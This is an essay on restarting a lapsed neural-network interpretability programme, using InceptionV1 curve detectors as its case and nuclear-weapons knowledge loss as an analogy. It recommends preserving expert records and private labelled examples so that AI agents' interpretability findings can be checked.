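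A programme can also keep its old data but lose the ability to use it. Gusterson (2005) describes American weapons scientists who could no longer carry out nuclear tests. They were trying to interpret test data from the 1950s and 1960s that had been left in filing cabinets, and to convert computer codes written for earlier machines.

### Two people restart a lapsed line

Suppose two programmers want to resume tracing circuits through InceptionV1's neurons, work that largely stopped after 2021. They have trained small networks but never studied neurons, and they don't know any of the original researchers. They aim to explain a family of neurons that nobody has explained.

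A team restarting the programme would first need to find the original weights, the activations those weights produce on a few fixed images, and the code that drew the curves in the 2020 study. It should also look for someone from the original team who would answer questions. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the loss of materials and institutions. Similarly, the new team would need funding and colleagues willing to criticise its results, as well as the files.

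The skills to relearn are sampling a neuron's whole range of activation, inventing rival explanations for its top examples, and recognising when multiplied weights give a false picture. The two programmers can practise on questions with known answers before they try anything new:

1. Run the same photographs through the original network and their copy, and compare the activations layer by layer.
2. Show the copy drawn curves at every orientation. The ten curve detectors should give ten bell-shaped responses with two gaps between them. If they don't, the fault is almost certainly in the setup.
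3. Repeat a known mistake. For neuron 345 in mixed3b, the multiplied weights should wrongly suggest that fine detail has no effect.
4. Label the same 60 neurons separately and compare the results.
5. Choose an unexplained family, write down what each neuron should do on new drawings, and only then run the test.

The comparison in step 4 needs a correction for chance. Suppose each person decides that 40 of the 60 neurons have one main meaning, and they make the same decision on 48. If they had decided at random, each saying yes two thirds of the time, they would have agreed on about

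60 × (⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓) = 33

They therefore achieved (48 − 33) / (60 − 33), or about 55%, of the possible agreement beyond chance. If the figure were near zero, they would have no shared standard and should not yet trust their labels. Even with a high figure, they could both be wrong, because two people can easily make the same mistake.

People restarting a programme would probably learn to read neurons fastest from a record of raw examples with an expert's judgments attached. For instance, a newcomer could spend a day or two sorting the images that Cammarata sorted for the curve study, then look closely at the ones they had sorted differently. The images would show what Cammarata counted as an imperfect curve better than a written definition could.

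Records of failed attempts would be most useful when the new team chooses a problem. The curve researchers reported that they had badly underestimated how long their work would take. If they had also listed the neuron families they abandoned, how long they spent on each, and why they stopped, the new team could avoid some of them or return to one with a better tool.

Recorded working sessions show what an expert checks after a surprising result, which papers usually leave out. But they take a long time to watch, so an index of the moments when the researcher changed their mind would make them more useful.

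### Keep the records or leave it to AI agents

Preserving tool-building skills is mostly wasted effort, because AI agents can already do much of the searching and reading and could work those skills out again later. For example, someone who had preserved the 2023 methods for reviving dead dictionary features would have gained little. As long as the weights survive, agents can also rediscover anything that is true of the network, and this will probably get easier.

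Agents can't recover from a model's weights what people tried, why they stopped, or how often a method misled them. They could repeat the failed experiments, but without a record they wouldn't know which ones had looked successful at first. Someone also has to check the agents' conclusions, and that is harder if nobody remembers how convincing a wrong answer can be.

The weapons laboratories had a similar problem during the three-year pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust the computer programs more, especially as experienced staff left. When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the programs had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on many weapons. An interpretability team that relied on agents' descriptions without testing them by intervention could become overconfident in the same way.

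Preserving records takes much less work than keeping a group of people in practice. If fifty practitioners each spent one day recording what they had tried and labelling a set of examples, that would take fifty working days in total. They have to do this while they still remember the work, but agents can rederive the tools later. I would therefore keep the records and let most of the tool-building skills lapse.

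 The case for this is strongest where the records would also serve as a test for the agents.

Such a test needs answers that the agents haven't seen. An agent trained on the Distill articles can repeat that neuron 3b:379 detects curves without examining the neuron, so practitioners should keep some labelled examples private. The most useful examples would be those that experts confidently mislabelled and later corrected, together with the evidence that changed their minds.
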